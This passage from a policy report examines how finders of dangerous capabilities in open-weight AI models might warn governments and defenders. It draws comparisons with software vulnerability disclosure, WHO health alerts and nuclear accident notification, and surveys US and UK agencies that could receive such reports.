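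It is also unclear when an embargo on a capability should end. An embargo on a software flaw normally ends with a patch. If a developer has announced a date for publishing the weights, as Z.ai did when it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, the embargo can end on that date. Once the weights are out, the finder has no such event to tie the embargo to and can only pick a date.

Partial secrecy is also harder. Project Zero can safely name a product because attackers would still have to find the flaw, which is the hard part. Someone who learns which open model has a dangerous capability often has little difficult work left, so leaving technical details out of a notice usually protects much less.

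Finally, the finder may be a competitor or a foreign government. CVD handles this fairly well. Google's Project Zero reports flaws in other companies' products, but those companies can usually reproduce a flaw themselves, so they need not trust Google's motives. The agencies that tested K3 were American and British, and Anthropic has published tests of GLM-5.3, a competing model. A Chinese developer or defenders in other countries may well see such findings as politics or marketing. They can check the findings only if they have enough hardware to run the model and access to the tests, some of which evaluators keep private. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle disputes over severity even between an AI company and an evaluator it had hired.

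### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

Cattell and colleagues made an early attempt to resolve these disputes. In their scheme, the developer publishes a model card, a document describing what the model is for (its intent) and its limits (its scope). A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside that intent and scope. The finder submits example inputs and outputs, and the developer accepts or rejects the report. If the developer rejects it, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the developer's confidential data before deciding.

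The panel would be valuable for capabilities too, but the definition leaves most of them out. A model that writes exploits on request may be doing what its developer intended, and Z.ai advertised GLM-5.3's skill at cybersecurity. The definition suits open models especially badly. Cattell and colleagues point out that Mistral, a French developer, released a base model for others to build on, with a sparse model card that in effect excludes many flaws. They would widen a model's scope to cover uses that become common, but a use connected with weapons would be dangerous long before then.

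*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has a much broader scope. It builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others and accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including any behaviour that lets someone violate a safety policy, even an unwritten one. It also accepts reports of hazards, meaning conditions that may lead to an incident, so a dangerous capability qualifies before it has hurt anyone. The online form has only six required fields. Near the start, the reporter states whether the problem has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The reporter can then send the same report to several organisations at once.

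FLARE-AI nominally covers capabilities, but its distribution list suits them less well. When the reporter names a model, the software selects that model's developers along with security teams, coordinators and incident databases. A water company or DNA company would hear about the report only if one of those recipients passed it on. Longpre and colleagues improved the form by watching security researchers use it, but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster responses.

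*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a better way to reach such defenders. It proposes coordination centres whose recipients subscribe to reports by subject. Meta might subscribe to reports on its Llama 3.3 model, while a government agency might subscribe to anything that affects cybersecurity. A DNA company could likewise follow biological findings without knowing which models exist.

*Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also argues that disclosure should do more to inform users of AI systems, not mainly vendors. It recommends publishing more working exploits, because AI systems differ so much that users can't otherwise tell whether a flaw affects them. This is sensible advice for protecting an AI system, but it would be reckless for a dangerous capability, because a working demonstration is often what an attacker lacks.

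The early-warning system of O'Brien and colleagues remains the proposal designed for capabilities. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) argue in a shorter version, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, that incident reports arrive too late to prevent the worst incidents, and that existing channels may already be adequate for vulnerabilities and news of attackers. They estimate that a coordinating office for capabilities would need 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That cost is low if even one report prevents a serious attack.

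### What a finder can still use

A known contact matters at least as much for reporting dangerous capabilities as for reporting software flaws. O'Brien and colleagues found that the US government had no clear place to receive voluntary reports. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI problems and found that many AI researchers did not know about the options. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Recipients badly wanted to know whether the finder had published the problem or was about to, but only two forms collected this. A finder should include it in the first message even if the form has no field for it.

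A default deadline is still useful, but it now forces a decision rather than a repair. Under Anthropic's policy, if a maintainer has not replied within 15 days, the company aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator. Someone reporting a capability could set a similar limit and then move on to another agency. The finder could also set a date on which secrecy ends unless a recipient can name protective work that needs more time. Ninety days would be far too long for anything that a public benchmark might reveal within weeks. CERT/CC recommends declaring the policy in advance so that the deadline surprises nobody.

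Some finders publish early because they fear losing the credit. Anthropic protects its claim by publishing a hash of each finding, which is a short code computed from the text that doesn't reveal what the text says. When the full text comes out, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that it matches the one published earlier. The same method would work for a capability report.

A neutral coordinator can help when the finder is a rival of the developer. CERT/CC invites vendors to comment and publishes their statements even when they disagree with its own assessment. It could offer a Chinese developer the same right of reply, but the developer might not consider it neutral because it is part of an American institute that runs a federally funded research centre. Repeating the test in a third country would probably do more to convince people.

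Finders also need legal protection, and rules written for software vulnerabilities may not suit model capabilities well. HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map* lists a French law that protects people who report vulnerabilities in good faith, provided they report only to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. A finder who also needed to alert DNA companies could not rely on a rule like that.

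The evidence can be a legal risk. FLARE-AI directs anyone reporting child sexual abuse material to other authorities and does not accept the material, because possessing it may be a crime. O'Brien and colleagues raise a similar concern that confirming a model can help to make something illegal may involve making it. A first report should therefore describe the evidence without attaching it, at least until the recipient has agreed on a lawful way to receive it.

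## What public-health alerting offers and where it stops fitting

Health authorities often have to warn each other about a threat that nobody can withdraw. A new virus has no vendor to patch it, and it may have infected people in several countries before a laboratory identifies it. In this respect, a dangerous capability in open weights is more like an outbreak than like a software flaw, because many separate authorities have to protect their own populations. Countries warn each other under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a binding agreement run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The IHR had 196 parties in September 2025, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025).

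### How a country raises the alarm

Before 2005, the Regulations required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The first known patients with SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, fell ill in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China reported the outbreak to WHO on 11 February 2003, when it had 305 cases and five deaths. The report came almost three months after the first known cases, which was late for anyone trying to contain the disease, but the delay broke no rule because SARS was too new to be on the list.

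Countries rewrote the Regulations in 2005 so that they would also cover unknown diseases. Officials now assess an event with four questions, set out in Annex 2:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* adds that countries must report four diseases in all circumstances: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, new subtypes of human influenza, and SARS.

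Each country has a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour, and WHO keeps its own contact points on duty. The focal point gathers information from hospitals, ports and other parts of government and sends WHO any notification within 24 hours of the assessment. The current text, in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), then requires the country to keep sending what it learns, such as laboratory results and numbers of deaths.

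The 24-hour limit allows more time than it seems to, because it runs from when officials have assessed the event, not from when a doctor first becomes suspicious. Countries including the United States, India and New Zealand also wanted a 48-hour limit on the assessment, according to proposals compiled by WHO (2023). The text adopted in 2024 has no such limit.

WHO can also act on reports from other sources, including doctors and journalists. It assesses each report and asks the government concerned to verify it. The government has 24 hours to reply with whatever information it has. WHO may keep a source's identity confidential only when it can justify doing so, which might deter people who fear their own government.

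Covid-19 tested this part of the procedure. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. According to WHO's timeline, it asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. The answer missed the 24-hour limit but came far sooner than the report on SARS. Because WHO could ask about a public notice, it depended less on a government volunteering the news.

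WHO sends countries the information they need to protect themselves, in confidence, but it must normally withhold a government's own notification until one of several conditions applies. These conditions include WHO declaring an international emergency, confirming that the disease has crossed borders, or finding evidence that attempts to contain it are unlikely to succeed. WHO may tell the public about an event if news of it is already out and people need a reliable account.

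### What changed in September 2025

The latest amendments, which took effect on 19 September 2025, created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely or at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and needs a rapid international response. The amendments also require each country to name a National IHR Authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations.

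Two changes from "may" to "should" are more relevant to early warning. A country that lacks the information to answer the four questions should now keep WHO informed anyway. If a government turns down WHO's offer to help assess a serious event, WHO should now tell other countries what it knows. Neither change creates a strict duty, but governments and WHO would find it harder to justify staying silent.

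The amendments also give countries something in return for reporting a disease. Once there is an international emergency, WHO must work to remove barriers to vaccines, tests and other products, which somewhat improves the reporting country's chance of getting them.

The amendments took effect without ratification because they bind every country that does not reject them by a deadline. The United States and a few other countries rejected them, so even a near-universal system can have an important gap. These countries mainly wanted to assert national sovereignty over health security, according to South Centre (2025), a think tank set up by developing countries.

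### Putting the four questions to a model

Suppose a university team finds that an open-weight model, after a few days of further training, can reliably write working attacks on a controller used by water companies in many countries. The developer's tests missed this, and no other open model can do it.

The question about serious impact applies well here. The team can estimate how many water companies use the controller and what a successful attack would do. It has no cases to count, so its answer is a forecast, but health officials may also answer yes based on an event's potential. The question about surprise is useful too. The answer is yes here but would probably be no for a model only slightly better than its predecessors, such as Kimi K3.

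The answer to the question about international spread is yes for every open model, including harmless ones, because anyone in the world can download the weights. The question therefore gives the team no information, and every finding about an open model needs only one more yes to require notification.

The second yes could come from the question about restrictions, and that answer would depend heavily on who made the model. Politicians in Washington already want to limit Chinese models, so a finding about one could easily lead to restrictions, while the same finding about a French model might not. The two-yes rule could therefore require an international alert about a Chinese model whose capabilities were neither serious nor surprising.

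A better rule for models would require serious impact for any alert, and also require either that the capability is unexpected or that some defender could act on the news. The water-company finding would easily meet this rule, but a finding that a model writes slightly better phishing emails would not, however many people had downloaded the model.

The procedure around the questions transfers better to AI models than the questions themselves. A finder needs a contact who answers at weekends and a way to consult someone before the tests are complete. The duty to keep sending information would also have helped with Kimi K3, whose preliminary assessment had no apparent follow-up.

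WHO's confidentiality rule works badly for open weights. WHO may share a government's notification once the disease has crossed borders or containment is unlikely to succeed. Published weights meet both conditions from the first day, so the rule would let WHO tell all 196 parties at once. Telling every government about a virus does not help it spread, but some governments run hacking groups that would want to use the model.

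### How fast the system works in practice

Public-health specialists measure their speed against a target called 7-1-7. It allows 7 days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, 1 day to notify a public health authority, and 7 days to complete the early response. The response has up to seven parts, including sending investigators, confirming the cause in a laboratory and informing the affected communities.

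*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. A larger study in Thailand, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, covered 1,435 events in 2024 and the first half of 2025.

| Target met | Five countries, 41 events | Thailand, 1,435 events |
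|---|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 54% | 85% |
| Notification within 1 day | 71% | 73% |
| Early response within 7 days | 49% | 83% |
| All three | 27% | 50% |

Officials in the five countries chose events that had usable records, so those percentages may not be typical. "Notification" here means a report to a domestic authority, so the figures do not measure how quickly anyone told WHO. The median time to notification was less than a day, although one report took 24 days.

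The delays in the five countries had ordinary causes. Low awareness among health workers was the most common obstacle to detection. Obstacles to notification arose most often at the middle levels of government, such as districts and states, and the most common was failure to report. A finding about a model could stall in the same way between a university's legal office and a national agency.

Officials may act faster when they fear a disease. Six of 11 outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fevers, such as Lassa fever, met all three targets, compared with none of the 10 outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, such as measles. In Thailand, officials reported 95% of events involving dangerous diseases on time, although they detected only 71% of them on time.

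None of the Thai events in hotels met the full target. Hotels have a commercial reason to keep outbreaks quiet, but guests may also fall ill after going home, so these figures do not prove that hotels hid anything.

The Evo 2 case fell well short of the 7-1-7 target, because Wei and colleagues published their report eight months after the model's release. The slowest detection among the 41 outbreaks took 157 days, or about five months. The comparison is a little unfair, since Wei's team knew the result before publishing it, but a one-day limit on notification does little good when discovering the problem takes most of a year.

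### The penalty for reporting

South Africa reported a new variant of the Covid-19 virus, soon named Omicron, to WHO on 24 November 2021. Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries the next day, and the United States restricted travel from eight countries in the region from 29 November. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill at genetic sequencing.

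The ministry had a point. Dutch scientists later found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. The bans may have given other countries a few extra days, but Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, when the variant was already spreading widely in both.

WHO had advised against blanket travel bans, but its recommendations are not binding. A country that goes further must explain its reasons to WHO within 48 hours. WHO cannot make it lift the ban or compensate anyone for the losses.

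The equivalent for an AI developer would be to report a dangerous capability in its model and then have hosting companies drop the model and governments ban it. A rival whose model had the same capability would keep its customers because nobody had tested that model. Other developers would learn to test their own models less thoroughly.

Suppose a developer cares only about its own losses. Let *R* be its loss if the capability becomes known, *L* the extra loss if people also learn that the developer hid it, and *q* the probability that both come out. The developer loses *R* if it reports and *q*(*R* + *L*) on average if it stays silent, so it does better by reporting only when *q* is greater than *R*/(*R* + *L*). That threshold is 50% if exposure of the silence would double the loss, and 10% if it would multiply the loss by ten. The model leaves out conscience and the chance that the capability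 becomes known without anyone learning of the silence.

Governments can change all three quantities. More outside testing raises *q*, and a legal duty to report can raise *L*. They can lower *R* by promising to test comparable models before restricting the one whose developer came forward. Developers would need to believe that promise, and the reaction to Omicron suggests they might not.

Developers sometimes have a reason to disclose a dangerous capability. Z.ai drew attention to GLM-5.3's hacking ability when it delayed releasing the weights, which was also good publicity for a coding model. Hacking skill has legitimate buyers, so a developer may even exaggerate it. Hardly any customers want a model that can help make a pathogen, so the risk that a developer will stay silent is greater for biological capabilities.

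### The nuclear alternative

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, hours after instruments at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

The Convention has a narrower trigger than Annex 2. A country must give notice when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. It must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the IAEA itself. The first message gives the time, place and nature of the accident. Further information, such as the probable cause, weather conditions and radiation measurements, helps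 the recipients predict where the material will go.

This is a useful model for the content of an AI warning because it focuses on what recipients need to protect themselves. Water companies would similarly want to know which equipment was at risk and what an attack would look like. The trigger fits less well because countries report a reactor accident, while a model with a dangerous capability may be working exactly as designed.

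Governments can also break the Convention with few consequences. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and scientists traced its probable origin to the southern Urals in Russia. Russia denied responsibility, and no country reported an accident.

Radiation monitors in other countries did at least detect the ruthenium. Open weights can also be checked by outsiders, since any competent tester can examine them without the developer's permission, which isn't possible with a closed model. A developer that stays silent about a dangerous capability is therefore more likely to be exposed if the weights are open. But a radiation monitor runs continuously and registers leaks that nobody expected, while a tester usually finds only the capability that the test was designed to measure.

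### Where an outbreak is a poor guide

An outbreak produces patients, who go to clinics even when their government doesn't want to admit that they exist. A dangerous capability can sit in published weights for months without any sign that an outsider could observe. Even when someone uses it in a cyberattack, the victim may not know which model helped. Waiting for cases, as disease surveillance does, would mean losing the chance to warn early.

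The Regulations also depend on every event occurring in a particular country's territory, so that WHO knows which government to ask about an outbreak in Wuhan. A model might be developed in China, hosted on an American website, found dangerous by a British team and used everywhere. If the Chinese government had held the first right to verify a finding about Kimi K3, as it would for an outbreak in China, the British and American agencies might have had to wait for its answer before warning their own companies.

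Countries agreed to report disease partly because each expected to need the others' reports. A country with an outbreak also suffers from it and often wants help. A developer has signed no such agreement, and the hospitals and water companies at risk from its model may be on another continent.

WHO can declare an emergency over, which nobody can do for a capability in released weights. WHO's temporary recommendations also lapse after three months unless it renews them. That expiry date would be worth copying in warnings about models, because new models come out so quickly. Once GLM-5.3 was out, a defender still relying on the July warning about Kimi K3 would have been preparing for the wrong model.

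### What governments have built for AI

No international agency does for AI what WHO does for disease. The closest thing to a standing network is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which does not include China. AISI (2026) lists the network's members as institutes in Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

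The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when members chose to focus on measurement and Britain became coordinator, according to the British government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the network issued guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). NIST (2026), CAISI's parent body, similarly describes the American contribution as work on better testing methods.

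The network does not appear to pass on warnings. It has announced no duty officers, reporting threshold or deadline. Its work could still make warnings more credible, because institutes that test models in the same way can check each other's results. Their staff will also know whom to call. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 showed that two members can work together quickly when they want to.

Governments have also issued joint warnings without a special AI channel. In June 2026, American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand officials together called for urgent action against AI-assisted hacking (Reuters, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, 2026). But these five countries have shared intelligence for decades, and a finder in Kenya or Brazil has no comparable arrangement to rely on.

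Broader plans are still at an early stage. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which commits them to share information and give early warning. It covers serious incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm", which could include a dangerous capability that nobody has used yet. It also acknowledges the risk from people removing models' safeguards.

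The signatories, however, agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism for sending alerts would help. Britain, France, Japan and Hugging Face signed, but the United States, China and the Chinese developers of the strongest open models did not.

After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let either government alert the other directly to a serious incident, and that their AI dialogue would also cover testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

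EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the U.S.-China channel, what either side should report or what would happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This risk is a good reason to agree on the equivalent of Annex 2 before the first emergency. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly argues that the two governments need to talk regularly.

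The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. President Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Even a working channel might not carry the warnings that open weights need. As Bessent described it, each government would report serious incidents involving its own models. If CAISI found a dangerous capability in a Chinese model before anyone had misused it, there would be no incident to report and the model would not be American. The health regulations address a similar case by asking countries to tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, about certain risks they detect abroad, such as infected travellers or contaminated imports. A channel for AI would need a similar rule for models downloaded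 from abroad.

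## Which government body to tell first

A finder who has reproduced a result needs a government body that can test the claim, keep it confidential, get it to defenders and, if necessary, order them to act. None of the available bodies can do all four. The US and UK government AI evaluators can test the claim. The two countries' cyber agencies know the people who run networks, but would need someone else to confirm the claim about the model. A new White House task force has the President's attention but has published few procedures.

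### The two evaluators

CAISI is part of NIST, a standards body in the US Commerce Department. Since June 2025 it has been the government's main contact for companies that want their AI tested, and its work covers hacking, biology and chemical weapons. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models for these risks before release. CAISI can test open weights without such an agreement.

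NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* came out on 12 December 2025, 36 days after Moonshot released the model. On CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known flaws in web software, the model solved 50.5% of tasks, against 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier open model. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, both solved 40%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss solved 49.5%. CAISI judged the improvement over DeepSeek V3.1 modest. It also found that people had downloaded Kimi K2 Thinking from Hugging Face only a tenth as often in its first month as DeepSeek R1, which gives defenders a rough idea of how far it had spread. Five weeks would be slow for an urgent warning, but CAISI and UK AISI assessed Kimi K3 within a week of its release.

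Companies may find it easier to confide in CAISI because NIST does not regulate them, a point Kraprayoon and colleagues made about CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. Outside researchers have a harder time reaching CAISI because it does not appear to offer a public form for reporting capabilities.

CAISI also depends on other agencies to reach defenders. In November 2024, its predecessor set up a task force for this called TRAINS. According to NIST, the members included the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-making, CISA, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. Those are many of the agencies a finder would want to reach, particularly with a biological result. It is unclear whether the task force still meets, so a finder should ask CAISI who else will see the report.

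UK AISI belongs to Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It also tests for cyber and biological risks, and in 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff. Like CAISI, it can't order a developer or a hospital to do anything. It coordinates the international network of AI institutes, so it is a sensible first contact for a finder whose country has no evaluator.

### The two cyber agencies

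CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, warns and assists the organisations that run American networks. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, directed it to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities improve their cyber defences. Kimi K3 puts organisations like these at risk. CISA can issue binding directives only to civilian federal agencies, so it can order the Department of Education to install a patch by a set date but can only advise a private hospital to do so.

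CISA has lost many of the people who would handle a report. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Trump administration cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, then proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) quotes an industry source who said the cuts had made it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. CISA has since been trying to refill its ranks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. A finder should still find a contact there before an emergency, and check that the contact still works there.

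CISA also helps run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House launched in July under the June order. Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury and has support from the Pentagon, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) describes a tool that CISA and the Treasury added in August to screen and organise flaw reports. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order a company to make them. At the launch, the administration had not said who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

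Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, though Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* says it will work only if companies trust it enough to share what they find. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned that Congress had authorised the core legal protections for such sharing only until 30 September 2026, so anyone relying on them should first check that they are still in force.

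The bigger problem with reporting a dangerous capability to Gold Eagle is that it only handles vulnerabilities. Someone who finds 40 flaws with an open model can submit all 40, but has no way to report how good the model is at finding them.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's electronic intelligence agency. It advises British organisations, helps them respond to serious attacks and runs a free service that alerts them to threats on their own networks. It takes reports of incidents, and of flaws in government websites when the finder can't reach the owner. Its work on AI has mostly been advice and broad forecasts, such as its May 2025 assessment of how AI would change cyberattacks by 2027. AISI does the detailed testing of models. Inside Privacy reports that in July 2026 the NCSC joined CISA, the NSA and Dutch and Japanese agencies in issuing guidance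 on disclosure practice. These agencies evidently know each other well, so a British finder can reasonably expect the NCSC to pass an urgent warning to CISA.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump created an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

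The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Its first decision was to commission a report on AI risk from the President's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, so the task force's interests are at least broad enough to include most dangerous capabilities.

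Michael's job is the most relevant to a finder. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that he is to build a system through which AI companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The leaders also told the companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". This is the closest thing the US government now has to an official channel for news about dangerous models, but the plan describes it as a channel for AI companies, so a university team that had retrained someone else's open model might have no way to use it.

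The SI Force has no new legal powers. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reports that it is concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael has also threatened to use export controls on companies that do not cooperate. Such threats may work on an American company that has not yet released a model, but they have little force once the weights are public, and even less if the developer is Chinese.

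OpenAI and Anthropic separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They consulted the government on "what to disclose and when", according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). On 5 December the White House promoted their joint statement alongside one made for the government by Clayton, the SI Force's chair. A large American company with a finding that important should probably tell the SI Force early. Anyone else would do better to start with an evaluator. CISA was not on the task force when Trump announced it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026), so a report to Clayton might take some time to reach a water company.

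| Body | Test the finding | Keep it confidential | Reach defenders | Order action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Yes, cyber and biology | Probably; not a regulator | Through other agencies | No |
| UK AISI | Yes, cyber and biology | Probably; not a regulator | Through the NCSC and foreign institutes | No |
| CISA | Not its main work | Yes, but check the current legal protections | Yes, US network operators | Civilian federal agencies only |
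| NCSC | Relies mainly on AISI | Yes, but part of an intelligence agency | Yes, UK network operators | No |
| SI Force | Through other agencies | No published rules | Through other agencies | Can press US companies using existing law |

### What O'Brien and colleagues proposed

A finder has to assemble a reporting route from these pieces because nobody has built the system that O'Brien and colleagues designed in June 2024. They interviewed 66 experts and identified four gaps in how the US government learned about dangerous capabilities. There were too few good tests and too little agreement on which capabilities are dangerous (the evaluation gap). Finders of all kinds had reasons not to tell the government (the reporting gap), and the government had difficulty using the reports it did receive (the coordination gap). No agency was clearly responsible for some of the risks, especially new ones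 such as AI systems that act on their own or deceive people (the defence gap).

Kraprayoon and colleagues propose that Congress create a single coordinator inside the government. The law would require some finders to report to the coordinator, and others could do so voluntarily. Important reports would go to working groups, each covering one type of threat and led by one agency. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest, for example, that the National Nuclear Security Administration lead the group on nuclear weapons. The working group would check the threat and plan a response with companies and outside experts. A threat that could kill hundreds or thousands of people would go to the President and the National Security Council.

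O'Brien and colleagues also wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute to help other agencies run or audit tests themselves. They proposed a common scheme for ranking reports, modelled on one CISA uses to decide how urgently to deal with a software flaw. Developers would accept reports from independent researchers, prepare plans for responding to them, and tell the working groups about capabilities that could help defenders.

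Many of the experts complained that definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. With vague definitions, companies that feared punishment for silence might report everything, while companies unsure whether the law protected their reports might not report at all. As an example of over-reporting, O'Brien and colleagues cite the flood of reports to the CyberTipline, the American hotline for child sexual abuse material. A coordinator with 15 staff could easily have the same problem.

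The design would need some changes for open weights. O'Brien and colleagues expected to start with the most advanced models, because these should show powerful new capabilities first. They accepted that better tools or training might later bring out similar capabilities in weaker models, and that the system might then need a wider set of finders. For open weights, those later discoveries are the main reason to have the system. A coordinator that listened mostly to five or ten leading companies would have missed the Evo 2 result.

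Only the evaluation gap has clearly narrowed since 2024. CAISI and UK AISI now regularly test important open models and publish the results. The defence gap is still clear in biology, where the June 2026 order assigned no one responsibility.

### The clearinghouse that lost its legal basis

Kraprayoon and colleagues proposed putting the coordinator in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. BIS already received reports on powerful models under President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results. It also had staff who understood AI hardware, and it knew the companies that rent out computing power.

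Three other government bodies were considered. The US AI Safety Institute had more technical expertise. CISA had experience passing threat information between agencies and companies, and its parent department also deals with terrorism and with chemical and biological threats. The Energy Department could run classified tests in its laboratories, but the office considered there was small.

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, as Mondaq notes. That ended the mandatory reports to BIS, which were the main reason for choosing it. Kraprayoon and colleagues had foreseen that a new administration might do this. As a fallback, they proposed voluntary agreements with the government that would keep a report confidential and prevent its use in an antitrust case. If no government office could do the job, they suggested an independent coordinator, perhaps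 at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. This still looks practical, since CERT/CC already knows how to handle secrets and does not need an executive order to exist.

The June 2026 order replaced only part of what the 2023 order had done. Developers may voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order does not cover biological capabilities or models whose weights are already public. The 2023 order would not have filled the gap on public weights either, because it put duties on developers, while outsiders find most of the unexpected capabilities discovered after release.

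### One coordinator or several reports

A single coordinator would save finders from needing to know which agency does what. It could also notice when several teams had reported the same model, and would limit how many people have access to the details. The US government has had trouble creating anything like this even for ordinary cybersecurity. Lawfare describes repeated, mostly unsuccessful attempts to make one White House office responsible for cyber policy.

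Channels have multiplied. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes federal, state and private initiatives for sharing flaws that AI has found. CISA has also been planning a centre where AI companies could share threat information. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said the government wanted to design the centre well enough that companies would not feel the need to set up "a separate, parallel group", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Some arrangements are not public, so an outside finder may not know to use them. In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August on secret safety measures between the administration and AI companies, and on lawmakers who called the administration's approach "ad-hoc".

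Sending reports to a single coordinator would not have prevented the confusion over encryption in early December, because the NSA put its name to two statements that seemed to conflict. On 2 December, according to Caputo and colleagues, the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster because of what AI companies had told it in private. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, and cryptocurrency prices plunged. The agencies needed to agree on what to tell the public, and they could have done so however many of them had received the original reports.

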